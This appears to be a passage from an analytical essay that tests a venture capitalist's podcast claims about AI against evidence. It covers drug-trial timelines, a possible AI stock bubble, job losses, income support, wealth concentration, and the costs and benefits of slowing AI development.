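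The most relevant experiment is only beginning. Fortune's *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor* (2026) reported in January that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared Life Biosciences, which David Sinclair cofounded, to begin a human trial. When Sinclair came on the show in April for Moonshots' *David Sinclair on the Longevity Pill, Age Reversal Timelines, and Updated Protocols* (2026), the trial was days away. Doctors would try to cure blindness by putting three of the Yamanaka genes, which can return adult cells to a younger state, into a patient's eye. The episode compares this to the Wright brothers' first flight. If the treatment works, it will be a remarkable one for eyes, but showing that anything similar makes people live longer would take many more trials, with enough follow-up to measure how long people live.

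At the summit, Blundin said the FDA slows products on their way to market, "which is kind of tragic". He has a point, since patients die waiting for drugs that turn out to work. But the agency's review is a small part of the wait. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, found that successful drugs in development between 2011 and 2020 took 10.5 years on average from the first human trial to approval. Regulatory review took only 1.3 of those years, and the three phases of trials took the other 9.2, because researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and see what happens. The FDA could accept smaller trials or earlier signs of benefit, and sometimes does, but then more drugs that don't work would reach patients.

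AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. BIO found that only about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials won approval. If AI raised that to 24%, companies would get three times as many medicines from the same trials, even if each trial took just as long. That would be a huge gain for health, but there would still be time for only about two full rounds of development, one after the other, before 2050.

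### Is it a bubble?

At the 2025 summit, el Kaliouby asked whether the "crazy" prices of AI start-ups made sense. Blundin said they were "definitely justified by the upside". He thought $50 million valuations for brand-new companies were rare, and that a good student team would typically get $10 to $15 million. He also thought the rapid increases after that were easy to justify, because the markets, such as the $10 trillion market for phone calls, were so much bigger than any before.

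He also described a portfolio company whose valuation had reached $2 billion in under two years, or about $20 million a week. Link had just spent $5.5 million on an apartment building, partly to house founders. He reasoned that saving a team two weeks of apartment hunting would create $40 million of value. This treats a rise in valuation as if it were money earned for each week of work. Anj Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, the other investor on the panel, was more wary. He had founded a company during the computer vision craze of 2017 and 2018, and recalled that about nine in ten of the start-ups with crazy valuations had since failed.

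When asked on the podcast whether AI was a bubble, Blundin pointed to technical progress. In the August 2025 episode, he cited a small model that had matched strong results on competition mathematics with a hundredth of the usual training data. He thought this was devastating for people who said AI was reaching diminishing returns, since data is only one of about eight things that can improve, and the gains multiply. He was right that progress would continue. But a bubble depends on whether buyers have paid too much, and they can overpay for technology that works. By September, the whole panel agreed that AI wasn't a bubble. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 197* (2025) points out that there was no real dissenter, and that the guests included the chief executive of Blitzy, the show's sponsor.

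Falling tech stocks tested that confidence in the fall of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that the main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out did worse. Diamandis (2026) noted in *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story* that stock in CoreWeave, which has more than $50 billion in loans and leases, had fallen over 30% in a month. Some of the company's bonds, he wrote, yielded 15% or 16%, which is what lenders ask for when they seriously doubt they'll be repaid.

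Diamandis argued that people were confusing two bubbles, one in AI demand and one in debt. Demand was holding up, with Anthropic earning $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, up from 40 cents eighteen months earlier. He saw the debt as the problem and expected an eventual crash, perhaps 30% in a single day. This argument came from Diamandis rather than Blundin, and it is more cautious than the position the panel took in 2025.

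Some analysts were worried about the profits themselves. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs, who saw no "valuation bubble" in technology, meaning share prices that are too high for the profits. But he thought there might be "an earnings bubble", in which prices look reasonable but the profits won't last. Nvidia's profits, for example, come largely from other companies' spending on data centers, and could shrink quickly if lenders stopped financing it.

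A crash would hurt the economy. The Carnegie Endowment warned, in its introduction to an interview with the AI critic Ed Zitron, that a wrong bet on data centers could trigger a recession and spread financial trouble around the world. About half of the 0.6% that Furman measured came from rising share prices, and a long enough fall in those prices would reverse that half. But a crash would not show whether AI can raise productivity over the next twenty years.

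Diamandis's example was the fiber-optic bust. Telecom companies spent more than $500 billion on cable, and by 2002 only 2.7% of it was in use. Many of the builders went bankrupt, but YouTube and Netflix later ran on their cable. Productivity growth did not track share prices in those years. The Nasdaq lost nearly 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet US output per hour grew by more than 3% a year from 2001 to 2004. Productivity growth then slowed to about half that rate for more than a decade, while technology shares recovered and reached new records.

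## Why does he think the benefits will outweigh the disruption?

In March 2026, on the Moonshots episode *Andrew Yang* (2026), Blundin responded to a school superintendent's question about how to prepare students for AI. He predicted "a lot of job displacement" and "a lot of social unrest", but added that "the tailwind is still in your favor in aggregate".

An economy can gain overall while millions of people in it lose, so Blundin has to explain how the gains would reach them. He argues that people can own part of the growth by starting or joining companies, and that they can also gain as buyers because AI makes the things they need cheaper. Diamandis has made the second argument in more detail.

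### Can everyone join a start-up?

Later that month, Diamandis recalled Blundin's often-repeated view that being an entrepreneur is the only career of the future, and added that it wasn't for everybody. "It is for everybody," Blundin replied. "There's no other path forward." According to StationLM's transcript, he then said that people who don't want to found a company can join one, invest early or become advisers.

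Blundin expected that if the economy grew tenfold in ten years, as Musk forecast, the money would go to people who own shares or physical assets. He said "it's not going into W2 paychecks" (a W-2 is the form on which American employers report wages). He therefore thought people need to get onto "cap tables", the lists of who owns a company's shares.

AI lets small teams do more. StationLM's *SpaceX Goes Public, Claude’s Mythos Release, and the US Data Center Delay* (2026) describes MedV, a one-person company that uses AI to sell weight-loss drugs at a rate of $401 million a year. MedV relies on other people to make the drugs and on doctors to prescribe them, but a company with sales like that would once have needed a large staff of its own.

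Older workers who lose their jobs may also make better founders than their children would. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2020 that the founders of America's fastest-growing new companies were 45 on average when they started them, and that experience in the same industry helped.

Blundin, though, mostly sees people who are unusually well placed to do this. His MIT students chose a course on starting AI companies, and Link picks its teams largely from MIT and Harvard. Yang loves start-ups and has founded several organizations, but he guessed that path would be wrong for 80% of people, including one of his two sons. Only about one in ten American workers is self-employed, and most of them are builders, cleaners, consultants and the like, who will never have valuable shares to sell. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year, and about half within five.

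Founders backed by venture capital do better on average. Robert Hall and Susan Woodward studied about twenty years of such companies and found that founders made an average of $5.8 million when they sold up or went public, but nearly three-quarters made nothing. Hall and Woodward calculated that a fairly cautious person with less than about $700,000 in savings would be better off in a salaried job. Link can spread its money over dozens of companies and profit from the few that succeed, whereas a founder has only one.

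Few people have savings on that scale. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses. Fewer than half could have paid a $2,000 bill from savings. They can rarely invest early either, because American rules restrict most private share offerings to people with high incomes or at least $1 million in assets. Blundin also told listeners, possibly as a joke, not to put the money in a 401(k), a retirement account. Many ordinary workers own shares only through these accounts.

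He can reasonably reply to Hall and Woodward that their comparison assumes the salaried job will still be there. If it won't, founding a company could be the better choice even at poor odds. As evidence that such jobs are disappearing, he cited one professor's figures, which put the share of their computer science students who had found jobs at 89% in the fall of 2023 and 19% in the spring of 2026. But the figures came from a social media account called Tech Layoff Tracker and cover only that professor's students, so they are weak evidence about graduates generally.

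Joining someone else's start-up is more realistic advice, but it conflicts with the first half of his argument, because companies that need fewer people will hire fewer. Ismail addressed this problem more directly in the same episode. He expects companies to need only 20 to 25% of their present staff, but he isn't worried because he thinks there will be five times as many companies. That would provide 100 to 125% of today's jobs, but only if the new companies employ as many people on average as the slimmed-down old ones. One-person companies wouldn't help much. America has roughly six million businesses with employees, so it would need about 24 million more.

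Temperament may be as big an obstacle as money. In the January interview with Musk, published by The Singju Post, Blundin said that people are used to being told what their challenge is and "haven't historically been very good at creating their own". Founders have to do that every day. He had no answer then, but in March he said somebody must invent a way to connect AI with happiness or a sense of purpose within a year, "because otherwise it's just chaos".

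### The job losses so far

Blundin told Yang that job loss was "a 2026 thing" and would be huge in 2027. Yang had warned that AI might displace 20 to 50% of America's 70 million office workers, or 14 to 35 million people, and expected large numbers of white-collar jobs to disappear within 12 to 18 months.

Some large employers had already made deep cuts. StationLM lists 16,000 corporate layoffs at Amazon and 30,000 jobs eliminated at UPS, and Block, the payments company, laid off 4,000 people. These cuts total 50,000 jobs, while US employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. AI wasn't the only cause of the cuts. UPS was also losing work because Amazon had begun to handle more of its own deliveries.

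Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, particularly when investors welcome that explanation. Shares in Block jumped 24% after its layoffs. But layoff figures also leave out people whom companies never hired. Yang thought they would suffer first, since "the easiest people to fire are the people you haven't hired yet". His own phone company had just decided not to hire a junior engineer because AI tools were good enough. Diamandis read out news consistent with this concern, reporting that the US economy had grown at the end of 2025 despite the weakest job creation since 2022. However, companies also stop hiring for other reasons, including high interest rates.

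Blundin's prediction for 2026 looked premature by late August, when the hosts themselves were discussing why only 4% of companies were cutting jobs because of AI, according to the Moonshots show notes. That 4% could still account for many jobs if it includes a few very large employers. Slow job losses are good for workers, but they complicate his case on costs, because a firm like the bank with the $4 billion payroll can save most of that money only by employing fewer people.

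### What if prices fall and so does your pay?

Universal high income is the purest version of the argument that lower prices will make people better off. Diamandis explained in March that if AI and robots push the price of everything down to the cost of electricity and raw materials, "any amount of money makes you wealthy". People could then live better even if their pay fell a long way.

For lower prices to make up for a pay cut, the percentage drop in prices must be at least the percentage pay cut divided by the share of spending that gets cheaper. Suppose a household earns and spends $60,000 a year, and 30% of that, or $18,000, goes on things that AI will make cheaper. If its income falls by 20%, it loses $12,000, so the prices of those things must fall by two-thirds to make up the loss. If its income falls by 40%, it loses $24,000 and is worse off even if those things become free. A household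 with no income would need everything it buys to be free.

Housing, the largest household expense, will be hard to make cheaper. It takes about a third of the average American household's spending. Yang put it first on his list of household costs, ahead of health care and education, and blamed local zoning rules. Blundin agreed that cheap housing takes years, and that "just getting it approved" is slow. Diamandis mentioned an "abundance XPRIZE" built around providing food, housing, water, energy and internet access for $250 a month. If anyone wins it, the argument from falling prices will look far stronger, though a person with no income still couldn't afford $250 a month.

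Most of the hosts accept that people will need some source of income. Ismail wants both universal basic income, which guarantees a minimum, and universal high income, which gives people a share of the gains. Wissner-Gross suggested free basic services, or dividends for everyone from a national fund like Norway's or Alaska's. In the January interview, Musk expected universal high income to be accompanied by social unrest, because so much change would frighten people.

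Blundin predicted "rampant social unrest" during a two-year window of heavy job losses "if we don't do something quick". (Moonshots lists this quotation as Yang's, but Yang credits the point to "Dave" a few minutes later.) Blundin backs sending out checks because it's quick, though he doesn't like it much. He said that people who are paid not to work lose their motivation "very, very quickly", as he thinks they did during COVID.

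The best American experiment suggests a milder effect. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with a group that received $50 a month. The people with the larger payments worked one or two fewer hours a week. That's a real but small drawback, although a permanent income large enough to live on might change behavior more.

He would rather subsidize work. If a company found "new productive things for people to do" that involved AI and had a long-term future, the government would pay half or three-quarters of the wages. This proposal is better than his argument against public works, which rested on the Cape Cod Canal and its traffic jams. People would keep their skills and habits, and private firms would choose the jobs. But firms also claim subsidies for people they would have employed anyway. David Autor and colleagues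 estimated that when the government covered payrolls in 2020, only 23 to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Limiting the subsidy to new kinds of work would help, but officials would then have to decide what counts as new. Ismail warned that Canada's schemes have so many rules that it hardly makes sense to apply.

Cost is a harder problem in the short run than later. Yang now thinks about $2,000 a month may be necessary. Paying that to 200 million people would cost $4.8 trillion a year, close to everything the federal government collects. Diamandis calculated that paying the same number of people $50,000 a year would cost $10 trillion, a third of US GDP. If the economy grew tenfold, even his version would take only about 3% of it. But Diamandis expects the difficult years to come first, in roughly the next three to eight, and people who lose their jobs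 then will need the money before that growth has happened.

### Owners, billionaires and governors

If Blundin is right that the gains will go to shareholders, little will go to the poorer half of American households, which own about 1% of the shares that households hold. The richest tenth own nearly nine-tenths. He expects the gains to be concentrated among companies too. In February, according to StationLM, he said, "You're either in or out. And if you're out, forget it", and contrasted the seven biggest technology companies with the other 493 in the S&P 500. He was talking about companies and their share prices, but most people work for companies that would be "out".

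The Industrial Revolution provides some support for his optimism about the economy as a whole, but it also shows that the gains can take decades to reach workers. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, British output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Wages caught up afterwards and workers' descendants became far richer, but a weaver who lost his trade in 1800 did not live to benefit.

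With the government paralyzed, Yang would prefer that billionaires start paying a basic income in places they care about. He cited Michael Dell and his wife, who put about $6 billion into children's accounts, at perhaps $250 a child. That's less than four days of the income Yang thinks people need. Blundin raised a different objection, which may be the most worrying thing he said in the conversation. He argued that for the first time in history, the richest people also control the media, and the head of an AI company controls what its AI tells everyone. He didn't suggest a remedy. When Yang brought up taxing billionaires, Blundin complained that a one-time tax leaves the same problem for the following year, which is true but isn't an argument against a recurring tax.

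Vinod Khosla, another venture capitalist and an early backer of OpenAI, believes in abundance at least as strongly as Blundin does. In July, Fortune (2026) described an essay in which Khosla argues that AI could eventually replace most jobs in fields such as health care, law and retail, and that the gains could in theory support a comfortable life for everyone. But he thinks politics will decide whether everyone benefits. He has favored a basic income to make that happen, but he doesn't predict that governments will adopt one, and as early as 2014 he warned that abundance would come with a massive gap between rich and poor.

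Blundin doesn't have much faith in politicians either. He told Yang that he and his colleagues meet governors all the time and that "the rate of motion is near zero", even though four years of AI progress are now like forty. When a listener asked who was planning for gig workers who might lose $400 a month, he answered that "nobody is thinking this through for you" and recommended asking an AI what to do next. His answer was honest, and an AI may well give good advice, but the advice wouldn't replace the lost income.

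In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think institutions change slowly, but they draw a different conclusion. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they're right, the slowness Blundin complains about also protects people from the two-year shock he fears, because a hospital or insurer that takes a decade to reorganize won't dismiss all its staff in 2027. But the benefits would take a decade too. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI's harms, whereas Blundin mostly advises individuals to go around slow institutions. The 4% figure fits their account better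 than his, though job losses could still speed up.

### Slowing down

By September 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for outside restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps how serious the stakes are. On September 10 the Moonshots hosts recorded an episode on whether to slow AI progress. They returned to the subject six days later and also discussed five possible bioweapon cases that Anthropic had flagged. The show notes list Blundin as a host of both episodes but don't include anyone's position, so it's unclear from them whether he favored a slowdown.

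His earlier remarks suggest he might oppose one, since he has told listeners to "rush" and has said that society underinvests in AI. But hardly any of his advice concerns the leading labs, and a person can hurry to start a company and still want those labs to take more care.

Blundin's weighing of costs and benefits doesn't include catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI contributes to killing an enormous number of people. The costs he listed for the superintendent were disruption, lost jobs, upset people and unrest. It makes sense to weigh those against large benefits because a society can recover from them, but it can't recover from extinction. His co-hosts do discuss such dangers, and StationLM summarizes an April conversation about keeping the AI that defends against cyber and biological attacks as capable as the AI that attackers use, but he still needs to count these dangers among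 the costs.

His own guardrail test, at about $6 million per life saved, gives an idea of how much it might count. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth amounts to about 8 million expected deaths. At $6 million each, avoiding that risk would be worth around $49 trillion, or more than two-fifths of what the world produces in a year. (Poorer countries spend much less to save a life, so the true figure on this test would be lower, but still enormous.)

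The same test can also favor speed, given what Blundin believes about medicine. Age-related causes kill roughly 100,000 people a day, or about 37 million a year. If AI is going to end deaths from old age, and a one-year slowdown postpones that by a year, the slowdown leads to 37 million more deaths. To save that many lives on average, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly half a percentage point. Some AI researchers think a careful year could easily achieve that, and others think the total risk is smaller than that. The slowdown would also lead to fewer deaths if clinical trials would hold up the cure anyway, as they probably would. This calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about the future generations that extinction would prevent should accept a much longer delay.
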